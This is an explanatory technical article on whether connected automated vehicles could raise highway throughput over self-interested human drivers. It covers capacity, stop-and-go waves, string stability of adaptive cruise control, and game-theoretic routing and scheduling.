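# Can coordinated automated vehicles move highway traffic better than self-interested human drivers?

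## What is being compared, and how highway traffic breaks down

A connected automated vehicle controls at least its own speed and exchanges data with other vehicles, the road or a server. On a highway, such vehicles could in principle follow one another more closely than people do, brake less sharply and take turns at crowded merges. Whether they would move traffic better than self-interested human drivers has no single answer, partly because the comparison replaces both human control with automation and self-interest with coordination. Either change can happen without the other. A car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses only its own sensors to hold its speed and its gap to the car in front, so it automates driving for its own occupant without coordinating with other cars. Human drivers can also be coordinated, as when they slow down together because a control centre has lowered the speed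 limit ahead of a jam.

The answer also depends on what one measures and on the penetration rate, the share of vehicles that have the system. A method that saves fuel may not change the number of cars that pass per hour. A system that works when every car has it may do very little when only one car in twenty has it.

### Flow, density and speed

Flow, or throughput, is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour, usually per lane. Density is the number of vehicles on each kilometre or mile of lane. One equation connects them:

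flow = density × speed

Knoop and Hoogendoorn (2023), in *Traffic flow theory and modelling*, show by counting vehicles that flow equals density times average speed. If every vehicle travels at 100 km/h, the vehicles that will pass a point in the next hour are those now on the 100 km of road before it. When speeds differ, the average must be taken over all the vehicles on a stretch of road at one moment. A roadside detector that averages the speeds of passing cars gives too much weight to the fast ones. On the A9 motorway near Amsterdam, the two averages differed by as much as 100%.

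The headway between two vehicles is the time between their rear bumpers passing the same point. A lane's hourly flow is 3,600 divided by the average headway in seconds. The time gap is slightly shorter than the headway because it covers only the clear distance to the vehicle ahead, not the vehicle's own length. Knoop and Hoogendoorn put typical minimum headways at around 1.5 seconds on a dry road, which gives 2,400 vehicles per hour in one lane.

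That matches the usual engineering measure of capacity, the highest flow that a lane or road section can sustain. The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference, gives a freeway lane a capacity of 2,250 to 2,400 passenger cars per hour, rising with the speed that drivers choose when the road is clear. TxDOT's *3.2.8 Validation*, a guidance page from the Texas Department of Transportation, reproduces the values. The manual also classes a density above 45 cars per mile of lane as failure, according to TxDOT's *9.3.4.2 Freeways*. At capacity, a lane carrying 2,400 cars per hour at 45 cars per mile moves at about 53 mph (86 km/h), with one car every 36 metres.

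The fundamental diagram plots traffic flow against density. On an almost empty road, each extra car adds to the flow because nobody has to slow down. Flow keeps rising with density until it peaks at capacity. Beyond the peak, speeds fall faster than density rises, and flow shrinks to zero at the density of a standing jam. Any flow below capacity can therefore occur in either free-flowing or congested traffic. A lane with 1,200 cars per hour may hold 17 cars per mile at 70 mph, or 80 cars per mile at 15 mph. A roadside counter registers the same flow in both cases, but the trip takes nearly five times as long in the congested one.

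Knoop and Hoogendoorn point out that the curve exists because drivers at a given speed leave, on average, the same distance to the car ahead. It therefore depends on driving behavior rather than the road surface, and automated vehicles that kept different distances would produce a different curve. Driving behavior also varies from person to person and from minute to minute, so capacity fluctuates. Flows just before a breakdown can be very high, but they are unstable and seldom last.

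### Bottlenecks and the capacity drop

A bottleneck is a place where capacity is lower than it is upstream. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) lists merges, lane drops, curves and narrow structures among the typical sites. A queue forms at a bottleneck whenever vehicles arrive faster than they leave. According to *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop* (2013), this happens at a merge when the combined traffic from the main road and the ramp exceeds the capacity of the road downstream.

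Once a queue has formed at a bottleneck, the flow leaving it usually falls below the capacity the bottleneck had a few minutes earlier, which engineers call the capacity drop. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, cite reductions of 3% to 18% at active bottlenecks, and *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) gives a typical figure of about 10% for merges, lane drops, tunnels and sags (dips where the road begins to climb).

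Even a 10% drop in capacity can greatly increase delay. Suppose a three-lane bottleneck can carry 7,200 vehicles per hour, and 7,500 vehicles arrive in the first hour, 4% more than capacity, followed by 6,000 per hour after that. Without a capacity drop, the queue grows to 300 vehicles and clears 15 minutes after the peak. If the outflow instead falls by 10%, to 6,480 vehicles per hour, as soon as the queue forms, the queue reaches 1,020 vehicles and takes more than two hours to clear after the peak. Drivers then lose about eight and a half times as much time in total.

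Han and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to late acceleration. In drone video of two road sections in Nanjing where joining and leaving traffic cross, they looked for "hesitant vehicles", which have slowed down and then start to accelerate later than normal following would predict. An empty space, or void, opens in front of each one. In one example, two vehicles reacted about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds late, and at the usual headways each delay wasted room for roughly two cars. Hesitation is temporary, and hard braking ahead or an aggressive lane change can cause it in any driver. Heavy trucks lag because they cannot accelerate quickly. Under an older hypothesis, very slow acceleration at the head of the queue also causes the loss at sags and tunnels, and operators of Japanese expressways have tried various ways of getting drivers there to speed up. Knoop and Hoogendoorn regard the exact cause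 as unknown, with lane changing the main rival explanation.

Some researchers doubt that the drop is general. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) reports published values from 2% to 25% and points to differences in how researchers define capacity. Some use the discharge rate that a site sustains while traffic queues at the entrances, and others use the highest five-minute flow recorded while traffic is moving freely. Almost any later average will look low beside a five-minute peak. The paper also describes work by Anderson and Davis, who averaged data from several hundred days at three Californian bottlenecks and found no evidence of a drop, provided that nothing had happened to the road itself. Most field measurements do show a loss, but its size at a particular site remains uncertain, and so does the benefit of preventing a queue there.

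### Stop-and-go waves

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards through the stream as drivers brake and accelerate. It can begin when one driver in dense traffic touches the brake. The driver behind notices a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk, and brakes harder. The next driver brakes harder still, and some way back the cars stop. This does not happen in traffic with string stability, where a disturbance shrinks as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. Drivers on a circular test track have produced stop-and-go waves without a merge or crash, but real roads also have many triggers. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) lists fixed and moving bottlenecks and lane changes alongside the instability of driving itself.

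The wave moves backwards because cars join the jam at its rear while others leave at the front. Suppose that each stopped car takes up 7.5 metres of lane and that each driver sets off 1.5 seconds after the car ahead. The front of the jam then retreats by 7.5 metres every 1.5 seconds, which is 18 km/h. The general rule for the boundary between two traffic states is

wave speed = (q₂ − q₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

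where q is the flow and k the density on each side. A standing jam has no flow and, at 7.5 metres per car, about 133 cars per kilometre. If traffic leaves it at 2,000 cars per hour and 90 km/h, the density ahead is about 22 cars per kilometre, and the formula gives −18 km/h, with the minus sign meaning against the direction of travel. Knoop and Hoogendoorn report about 18 km/h on the Dutch A4 motorway. Ji and colleagues find 10 to 20 km/h in the literature, and the waves in *Freeway Traffic Oscillations* ran at 22 to 24 km/h.

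Unlike a wave, the head of a queue at a bottleneck stays at the merge or lane drop until demand falls. Waves and queues often occur together, which makes it easy to blame a wave for delay that the bottleneck causes. When a wave moves back through a long queue behind a lane drop, drivers inside it stop and start, burn fuel and run a higher risk of a rear-end collision, but cars still leave the lane drop at the same rate as before. *Freeway Traffic Oscillations* reports several days of freeway observations in which waves had no effect downstream of the bottleneck and shifted the tail of the queue by no more than about 16 vehicle spacings. Smoothing such a wave would make the wait more pleasant but not much shorter, because removing a wave does not by itself add capacity.

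A stop-and-go wave elsewhere on the road can hold traffic back. Knoop and Hoogendoorn put the outflow from such a wave about 30% below free-flow capacity, so a wave in heavy but moving traffic acts as a travelling bottleneck. *Capacity drop*, by Yuan, Knoop and Hoogendoorn (2015), compares waves and standing queues at the same places on three-lane Dutch freeways. On 18 May 2009, a wave that had started further downstream moved back over a lane drop on the A4. Traffic left the wave at 5,400 vehicles per hour and the standing queue that followed it at about 6,000. Over six days, outflow rose with the speed of the cars inside the congestion, from 5,220 vehicles per hour at about 6 km/h to 6,840 at about 61 km/h. There were only twelve observations, and Yuan and colleagues caution that weather and the share of trucks shift the numbers from site to site. Han and colleagues propose that the difference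 arises because the slowdown spreading back from one hesitant vehicle can absorb the void in front of another. How often this happens depends on where and when the hesitations occur.

Damping a wave upstream of an active bottleneck should therefore mostly reduce fuel use and braking. Preventing a wave downstream of the bottleneck, or on an open stretch of road, may also increase flow, up to the limit set by the nearest bottleneck. *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) contrasts bottlenecks, which engineers can relieve by rebuilding the road, with waves, which require a change in how people drive.

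### Five kinds of driving

Human drivers are the baseline, and their self-interest explains part of what goes wrong. FHWA's *Recurring Traffic Bottlenecks* notes that larger gaps make phantom jams (waves with no visible cause) less likely, but that many drivers speed up or change lanes to fill any gap that is large enough. A driver who leaves a useful gap therefore tends to lose it. Self-interest doesn't explain late acceleration, which gains the hesitant driver nothing. A quicker controller could fix that without any agreement among drivers.

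None of the automated alternatives requires a driverless car. The standards body SAE rates automation from level 0 to level 5. ACC and cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) are level 1, because they control only speed and the driver still steers. CACC adds radio data from vehicles ahead; according to Iteris' *VS14*, its purposes are quicker response, shorter time gaps and steadier flow. A platoon is a group of vehicles following closely under shared automatic control, which may include steering. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) for Truck Platooning* reports that truck platoons have generally kept a fixed distance between vehicles, whereas with a fixed time gap the distance grows as speed rises.

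A wave-smoothing vehicle drives among ordinary cars and adjusts its speed to damp traffic waves for the cars behind it. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) treats such vehicles as moving versions of traffic lights and toll gates. Each vehicle needs a target speed, which it can calculate from the traffic around it or receive from a planner that has data on the whole road.

| Kind of driving | Automated? | Communicates? | Serves the whole stream? |
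|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | No | No | No |
| ACC | Speed and gap | No | No, its own occupant |
| Single wave-smoothing vehicle | Speed and gap | Not necessarily | Yes, chiefly the traffic behind it |
| CACC or platoon | Speed and gap; sometimes steering | Yes, with vehicles ahead | In part; its own members first |
| Vehicles with speeds from a central planner | Speed and gap | Yes, with a server | Yes |

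Comparing human drivers with ACC comes closest to isolating the effect of automation, and comparing ACC with CACC comes closest to isolating the effect of communication. An experiment that compares human drivers with a fully connected platoon changes everything at once, so a good result can't be attributed to any one change. The table doesn't include coordinated human drivers, which is the case that variable speed limits, posted limits that change with traffic conditions, provide.

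### Where a gain could come from, and how to measure it

Shorter gaps are the most direct source of gain. If every vehicle followed at a headway of 1.0 second instead of 1.5, a lane would carry 3,600 vehicles per hour instead of 2,400. In mixed traffic, the gain depends on how many vehicles can keep the shorter headway, and a vehicle that relies on radio messages can do so only behind one that sends them. Damping traffic waves could also help, though for the reasons above it is more certain to save fuel than to raise flow. Finally, vehicles could make better use of bottlenecks by accelerating promptly out of a queue, merging in an orderly way, or arriving at a rate just below capacity so that no queue forms. They could also spread out over routes and departure times. Drivers choosing for themselves do this imperfectly, since traffic can settle into a user equilibrium, where nobody gains by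 switching alone.

Researchers judge success by throughput, travel time, fuel and safety, and improving one does not always improve the others. Higher throughput at one site may not shorten trips if the extra cars run into what FHWA calls a hidden bottleneck, a restriction further on that caused no trouble only because the first one was holding traffic back. Travel time also depends heavily on demand. Extra capacity saves no time on a half-empty road, but in the three-lane example above, avoiding a 10% drop spared drivers most of their delay. Braking and accelerating affect fuel use even when the flow stays constant. Fewer waves improve safety by reducing sudden stops, but shorter gaps leave less time to react when a message arrives late or a brake fails.

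## What car-following theory predicts about gaps and waves

Car-following theory predicts how a whole lane of traffic will behave from how each vehicle reacts to the one in front. Applied to connected automated vehicles, it estimates how many more vehicles a lane could carry at shorter gaps. It also shows when such closely spaced traffic would damp a stop-and-go wave and when it would make it worse.

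### Capacity from the time gap

At a steady speed, each vehicle needs room for its own length, for the distance it would keep from the next car at a standstill, and for the distance it covers during its time gap. Let L be the vehicle length plus the standstill distance in metres, v the speed in metres per second and T the time gap in seconds. Each vehicle then occupies L + vT metres of lane, and density times speed gives the hourly flow:

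q = 3600v / (L + vT)

*Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) puts the average time gap at about 1.4 seconds for manual driving and about 0.7 seconds for CACC. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and with L = 7 metres, the formula gives about 2,200 vehicles per hour for the longer gap and 3,860 for the shorter one. Halving the gap raises capacity by 75% rather than 100% because L stays the same. At 15 m/s, the gain is only 60%, because L makes up a larger share of the space between successive vehicles' front bumpers.

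These figures assume that every vehicle uses the short gap. In practice, engineers would probably break the stream into strings so that other cars can get in and out between them. Liu and colleagues use strings of at most ten vehicles, with 1.5 seconds between strings. The average gap is then 0.78 seconds, and the formula gives about 3,550 vehicles per hour. This figure excludes the lane-changing losses that their simulations include.

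### Why the gain comes late

Behind a car that sends no data, a CACC vehicle has to keep the ordinary gap. Suppose that a share p of vehicles has the system and that they are scattered at random. The chance that a vehicle and the one in front of it both have it is p², and the average gap is

0.7p² + 1.4(1 − p²) = 1.4 − 0.7p²

The share of cars that can use the short gap is the square of the share that have the system, so when one car in five has it, only one in twenty-five can use the short gap. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) derives this rule and a simpler one for automated vehicles that can follow any vehicle closely. The table applies both rules to the gaps above, at 30 m/s.

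| Share equipped | Capacity if the short gap works only behind an equipped vehicle | Capacity if it works behind any vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 20% | 2,240 (+2%) | 2,410 (+9%) |
| 50% | 2,470 (+12%) | 2,810 (+27%) |
| 80% | 3,040 (+38%) | 3,350 (+52%) |
| 100% | 3,860 (+75%) | 3,860 (+75%) |

Under the squared rule, about half of the total gain comes after four in five cars have the system, mainly because pairs of equipped vehicles are rare at first. Flow also depends on the inverse of the space per vehicle, so saving a metre increases flow more when vehicles are already close together. That is why even the right-hand column rises faster towards the end.

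Equipped cars could raise capacity more at a low penetration rate by gathering into long platoons. Nearly every one of them would then follow another equipped car, and capacity would approach the right-hand column. At 50% penetration, the gain would rise from 12% to almost 27% with no change in the vehicles. Lazar and colleagues note that capacity falls between the two rules when vehicles rearrange themselves into platoons. A reserved lane is a cruder way to group equipped cars. Hussain, Ghiasi and Li (2016), in *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate that giving equipped vehicles one lane of a congested two-lane road raises total flow at penetration rates from 21% to 90%, if those vehicles follow human drivers no more closely than people do.

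Hussain and colleagues also allow a separate headway for each of the four pairings of leader and follower, and their examples show how much the early gain in capacity depends on the mixed pairs. They set the headway at 1.8 seconds between human drivers and 0.45 seconds between automated vehicles. When 20% of vehicles are automated, capacity rises by about 3% if mixed pairs also keep 1.8 seconds, and by about 16% if they keep 1.2 seconds. But the larger gain requires people to follow automated vehicles more closely than they follow each other, an assumption for which the paper offers no evidence.

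Capacity can also fall at first. If equipped cars in the example with gaps of 1.4 and 0.7 seconds keep a cautious 1.8 seconds behind human drivers, capacity stays below the all-human level until about 36% of vehicles have the system.

### A linear model of cruise control

The capacity formula describes traffic in which nobody changes speed. To find out whether a small change dies away, one needs a rule for how each vehicle reacts. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe ACC with a linear rule:

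acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(v_lead − v)

Here, s is the clear distance to the car in front, η is the distance the system keeps at a standstill, and v_lead is the speed of the car in front. The first term corrects the gap and the second matches the leader's speed. The gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds. With k₁ = 0.2 per second squared, a gap that is 5 metres too long produces an acceleration of 1 m/s². With k₂ = 0.2 per second, a leader that is 5 m/s faster produces the same acceleration.

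Now suppose that traffic is moving steadily and the leader's speed departs slightly from the common speed, by u_lead. The follower's speed departs by u, and the gap changes at the rate u_lead − u. Differentiating the rule once with respect to time gives

u″ + (k₁T + k₂)u′ + k₁u = k₂u′_lead + k₁u_lead

If the leader's speed swings up and down regularly, the follower's speed settles into a swing of the same period. Write ω for 2π divided by that period, and G for the size of the follower's swing relative to the leader's. Then

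G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²]

String stability requires G to be no greater than 1 at every ω, which means that the top of the fraction must never exceed the bottom. Expanding the bottom, cancelling the terms common to both and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + k₁(k₁T² + 2k₂T − 2) ≥ 0

The ω² term helps with quick oscillations but vanishes for very slow ones. The inequality therefore holds at every frequency only if

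k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A longer gap or a stronger response makes a string more stable, but the standstill distance η does not appear in the condition, so keeping further apart when stopped makes no difference. The condition also applies to human drivers if we assume they follow the same kind of rule with different parameters. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) gives an equivalent condition for a ring of human-driven cars and interprets it as a requirement that drivers respond quickly enough to differences in speed.

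### A worked case

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) gives T = 1.5 seconds and k₁ = k₂ = 0.2 as an example of an unstable system. The left side of the condition is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, about half of what stability requires. If we ignore the small sensor delay in the paper's version, every oscillation with a period longer than about 14 seconds grows as it passes from car to car. Growth is largest at a period of about 21 seconds, where each car's swing is 12% larger than that of the car in front. A driver would notice little wrong with their own car, but the disturbance grows 2.2-fold over seven cars and tenfold over twenty.

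One remedy is to keep a longer gap. With the same gains, the condition holds from T = 2.3 seconds, but capacity then falls from about 2,080 vehicles per hour to 1,410. The alternative is to use stronger gains, which must be very strong at short gaps. With T = 0.7 and k₁ = 0.2, k₂ must be at least 1.36, so a leader going 5 m/s slower would trigger braking of nearly 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Automation therefore doesn't guarantee smooth traffic, and all seven production models that Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested were string unstable.

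### Adding the leader's acceleration

A sensor-based system has to wait until the leader's braking has changed the gap or the relative speed. A radio message can report the braking itself. CACC can use it through one more term:

acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(v_lead − v) + k₃ × (leader's acceleration)

The same derivation now gives

(1 − k₃²)ω² + k₁[k₁T² + 2k₂T − 2(1 − k₃)] ≥ 0

As long as k₃ is below 1, the condition for string stability becomes

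k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2(1 − k₃)

With k₃ = 0.5, the threshold falls from 2 to 1, and the vehicle in the worked case now exceeds it, at 1.05. Each car shrinks a disturbance with a 21-second period by 11%, so less than half of it remains after seven cars. This improvement comes from communication alone, because nothing else about the vehicle has changed.

Communication also raises capacity by about half when k₁ = k₂ = 0.2, because the shortest stable gap falls from 2.3 seconds to 1.45. But if 20% of cars were equipped and randomly mixed with the rest, four out of five equipped cars would have no message to use and would behave like the original, unstable version.

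### What delay does

Real engines and brakes respond late. If the response lags by τ seconds, a car with strong gains corrects for a situation that has already changed, and overshoots. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, show that the condition above is then no longer enough. They add a ceiling on the gains:

k₁T + k₂ ≤ (1 − k₃²) / 2τ

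The threshold sets a minimum for the gains and the ceiling sets a maximum. Both can hold only if

T > 2τ / (1 + k₃)

A vehicle with a delay of half a second and no radio therefore needs a gap of more than 1 second, regardless of tuning. With k₃ = 0.5, the gap only has to exceed 0.67 seconds. So for a vehicle with this delay, the 0.7-second gap in the capacity example is impossible with ACC but just possible with CACC. Ma and colleagues simulate this case with k₁ = 0.06 and k₂ = 0.7, which satisfy each of the two conditions by only about 1%.

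Raising k₃ further doesn't remove the limit. Ma and colleagues prove that at k₃ = 1 any delay lets some fast oscillation grow, so with data from only one vehicle ahead the gap must always exceed τ. Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, find that the limit can fall towards 2τ / (1 + r) if each vehicle receives the position, speed and acceleration of the r vehicles ahead of it. For a half-second lag and three vehicles ahead, that is 0.25 seconds. They are considering trucks, for which a 1-second gap at motorway speed is 30 metres, too far to save much fuel by slipstreaming.

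These formulas assume that radio messages arrive instantly and that the car does what its controller commands. A late message weakens the benefit of k₃, and a lost one removes it while the car is still following at a gap that is stable only with radio. Production ACC has a planner, which chooses a target speed or acceleration, and a lower-level controller, which works the accelerator and brakes. In *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used open-source software on a 2019 Honda Civic and found that a slow lower-level controller could make the car string unstable even when the planner was stable in theory. The linear model omits the lower-level controller, so a car can meet the model's stability condition and still amplify waves.

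### Why a fixed distance is harder than a fixed time

A platoon could save the most road by keeping the same distance between vehicles at every speed. In the model this means T = 0, which makes the left side of the stability condition zero whatever the gains, so without communication it can never reach 2.

The physical reason is that when the leader slows to a lower steady speed, the follower responds a moment later and the gap shrinks. Under a fixed-distance rule, the follower has to recover all the lost distance by driving more slowly than the leader for a while, and the next car has to slow down even more. Under a fixed-time rule, the proper gap shrinks as speed falls, so the follower has to recover only some of the lost distance, or none, and may not need to drop below the leader's speed.

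An acceleration message from the car in front doesn't solve this on its own. The threshold reaches zero only at k₃ = 1, where each car would have to copy the car in front perfectly, which delay makes impossible. According to Darbha and colleagues, a fixed-distance platoon is certain to be string stable only if the lead vehicle broadcasts its data to every member. If each vehicle receives data only from a fixed number of vehicles ahead, a long enough platoon always amplifies disturbances. The most compact formation therefore depends on one radio link from the first vehicle to the last, which becomes harder to maintain as the platoon grows.

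### One steady car among many

Because each car multiplies the disturbance it receives, what matters for a mixed string is the product of all the G values. Six cars that each add 12% double a disturbance. If the seventh passes on only half of what reaches it, the disturbance leaves the group no larger than it came in. In logarithms, with a share p of automated vehicles, the condition is

p ln G_automated + (1 − p) ln G_human ≤ 0

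and it must hold at every frequency. This is the theoretical basis for wave-smoothing vehicles. It needs no radio and no equipped neighbour, so it avoids the squared rule that holds back the capacity gain.

How many such cars traffic would need depends heavily on how they are allowed to behave. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that a single one can always stabilize a ring of human drivers. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, limit the gains and still find that one automated vehicle can offset up to 184 drivers. But in the notation used here, their solution has k₁ = k₂ = 0.01 and an effective T of 199 seconds, so the car hardly reacts to its gap. If traffic ahead slowed by 1 m/s and stayed slow, the car's gap would have to shrink by 199 metres before it settled, and the car would hit its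 leader long before that. Bahavarnia and Taha themselves warn of a "huge gap" between the theory and practical conditions.

*Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2026) gives a more believable answer under narrower limits, where the gains correspond to a time gap of about 1.5 seconds and a brisk response. Four automated vehicles then stabilize 24 identical drivers, and five do so if the drivers' responses vary by up to 15%, so about one car in six or seven is automated. Using fewer automated vehicles leaves less margin for error. With 12 drivers, one automated vehicle was enough, but cars strayed 28% further from their proper positions than with three, and the system was 92% closer to instability.

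A car that holds a steady speed also needs a gap large enough to absorb the speed changes of the car ahead. Slow waves are the hardest to remove because they require the largest gaps. If the leader's speed rises and falls by 2 m/s around its average over a 21-second cycle, the gap varies by nearly 7 metres in each direction. If the cycle takes two minutes, the gap varies by 38 metres in each direction, almost all of the 45 metres that a 1.5-second gap provides at 30 m/s.

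*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that automated vehicles can also cause a serious problem when many follow one another, even if each amplifies slow disturbances only slightly, because the amplification multiplies from car to car. Grouping equipped cars, which produces the capacity gain at a lower penetration rate, would then also produce the instability at a lower rate. Mixed traffic can have a higher capacity than human traffic and still be closer to breaking down, and this can't be determined from the penetration rate alone.

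### What the equations assume

All of these results concern a single lane, and most assume identical vehicles. Bahavarnia and Taha's result, which adds one vehicle when drivers are mixed, suggests that moderate variety changes the numbers more than the principle. But a heavy truck in a string of cars has a longer delay and weaker acceleration, so the shortest stable gap for the cars may be too short for the truck.

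The stability conditions hold only for small disturbances, because the linear rule has no limit on braking. *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) points out that a string-stable system can still have collisions. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, 23 metres apart (a 0.7-second gap plus 2 metres). The leader brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56 metres. The follower reacts 0.3 seconds later, can brake at only 6 m/s², and needs 84 metres to stop. It has only 79 metres, so it is 5 metres short, even if the pair would smooth out ordinary changes in speed.

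Finally, the model does not include vehicles cutting in. At 30 m/s, a 1.4-second gap plus 2 metres leaves 44 metres between cars. A 5-metre car that moves into the middle of it leaves less than 20 metres on either side, and the driver or controller behind must slow down to restore the gap. The stability condition does not prevent this new and fairly large disturbance. Shorter gaps discourage drivers from cutting in but leave less room for vehicles that have to merge. Longer gaps absorb waves better, but FHWA's observation that drivers fill them suggests they would attract more cut-ins.

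## What game theory says about self-interested and coordinated driving

The models in the previous section take each vehicle's behavior as given. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it can explain why drivers who each choose sensibly still produce slow traffic. It also gives limits on how much they could gain by coordinating their routes, departure times and gaps.

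### The delay that drivers impose on others

A driver who joins a busy road counts the length of their own trip but not the time that everyone else loses. If t(x) is the travel time when the flow is x, one more unit of flow raises total travel time by

t(x) + x·t′(x)

Here, t(x) is the new driver's own travel time, and x·t′(x) is the total delay to the drivers already there. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour use a road that takes 10 minutes, and one more car per hour adds 0.3 seconds to every trip. The other drivers then lose a total of 600 seconds, or 10 minutes, which is as long as the new driver's whole trip. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, show that self-interested traffic differs from optimal traffic essentially only because drivers ignore the delay they cause others.

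Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, proposed two criteria for how traffic might divide among routes. In a user equilibrium, all routes in use take the same time and no unused route is quicker, so no driver gains by switching. In a system optimum, the average journey time is as low as possible. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, observe that real city traffic is probably closer to the user equilibrium.

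A two-road example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows how self-interested and coordinated driving differ. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The variable road is never slower than the fixed one, so self-interested drivers all take it, and every trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers took the fixed road instead, their trips would still last an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes without making anyone's trip longer. This split doesn't last, though, because each driver on the fixed road could save almost half an hour by switching.

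### The limit on gains from better routes

In Pigou's example, self-interested route choice makes total travel time 4/3 of the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos prove that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any network where the travel time on each road rises linearly with its flow. Researchers call the worst such ratio the price of anarchy. Coordinating routes perfectly can therefore save at most a quarter of total travel time in such networks. They also assume that the number of trips is fixed, that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, that drivers know the travel times, and that traffic has settled into a steady pattern.

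Real delays rise more steeply as a road fills up. A standard planning formula, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, makes the added delay proportional to the fourth power of flow. For such curves, Roughgarden and Tardos's result implies that self-interested traffic takes at most about 2.15 times as much total travel time as optimally routed traffic, so coordination could save up to 53% of that time. With no restriction on how steeply delay rises, this ratio has no limit. However, self-interested traffic never takes more total time than optimally routed traffic with twice as many trips.

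These are worst cases, and coordination gains much less on many networks. Wardrop calculated both patterns for a hypothetical choice of three routes and found that the advantage of the optimum was "not very great". The advantage can also be zero. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, prove that self-interested and public-spirited drivers rank routes in the same order if every route takes the same time when empty and delay on every route grows as the same power of its traffic. Assigning cars to two identical lanes would then save nothing, because self-interested drivers already split evenly between them.

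The formulas assume that travel time depends only on flow. On a highway, however, a congested lane can have a low flow and a long travel time, as Lazar and colleagues acknowledge. The 4/3 limit therefore doesn't apply to gains from preventing a queue or a capacity drop.

### Choosing when to leave

The economist William Vickrey's 1969 bottleneck model includes queues explicitly. Drivers choose when to leave home by weighing time in the queue against arriving too early or too late.

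Suppose that 7,200 drivers all want to pass a bottleneck at 9:00, and that it can carry 7,200 vehicles per hour. The rush must last an hour, so most of them will pass at another time. Let a minute of earliness be half as bad as a minute in the queue, and a minute of lateness twice as bad. In equilibrium, no departure time can be better than another:

| Passes the bottleneck at | Time in queue | Cost of being early or late | Total, in minutes of queueing |
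|---|---|---|---|
| 8:12 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 8:36 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 9:00 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 9:12 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The average driver queues for 12 minutes, or 1,440 hours in total for the whole group. If each driver left home later by the time they spend in the queue, they would reach the bottleneck at a steady 7,200 per hour and pass it at the same moment as before. The queue would vanish, and the average cost would halve from 24 minutes to 12, with no change in the bottleneck's capacity.

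Scheduling would help even more at a bottleneck with a capacity drop. If the queue reduces the outflow by 10%, the rush of self-interested drivers lasts 67 minutes and each driver loses the equivalent of about 27 minutes. Scheduled departures would keep the outflow at 7,200 vehicles per hour and the average loss at the equivalent of 12 minutes.

But once the queue is gone, the 9:00 slot is much better than the 8:12 slot, and everyone will want it. A schedule therefore needs enforcement or a price. It doesn't need automated vehicles, because people can follow a departure time too, though automated vehicles might keep to it more precisely.

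### Leaving a gap

A wave-smoothing vehicle approaches a jam slowly so that it doesn't have to stop. If nobody cuts in, this doesn't delay its occupant, because the cars ahead determine when it can leave the jam. Driving this way also saves the fuel needed to get back up to speed, so a purely selfish driver should do it.

Smoothing traffic benefits a driver less when other cars fill the gap ahead. At a flow of 2,000 vehicles per hour, each car that cuts in delays the smoothing car by 1.8 seconds, which is worth about 0.75 cents if time is worth $15 an hour. Avoiding a stop from 20 m/s saves a 1.5-tonne car 300 kilojoules of energy. If the engine turns a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion, that saves roughly 0.04 litres of fuel, or 4 cents at $1 a litre. At these prices, the driver still benefits from smoothing if up to five cars cut in, but loses 3.5 cents if ten do.

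Smoothing may still be worthwhile for the road as a whole. The cars that change lanes free up places in the lane they leave, so the time gained there roughly balances the time lost in the lane they enter. Nothing offsets the fuel savings. If 20 cars behind the smoothing vehicle also avoid a stop, they save up to 80 cents in total. But the smoothing vehicle's driver receives none of that money, and does better by closing the gap.

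Smoothing is thus most likely to benefit the vehicle that does it where few cars can cut in, or where stopping is expensive, as it is for a heavy truck. An electric car that recovers its braking energy has less to gain. If the company running the smoothing vehicle also ran a twentieth of the cars around it, on average one of the 20 cars behind would be its own. The 4 cents that car saved would cover the smoothing vehicle's 3.5-cent loss, provided that the places the company's cars gained and lost in the two lanes cancelled out.

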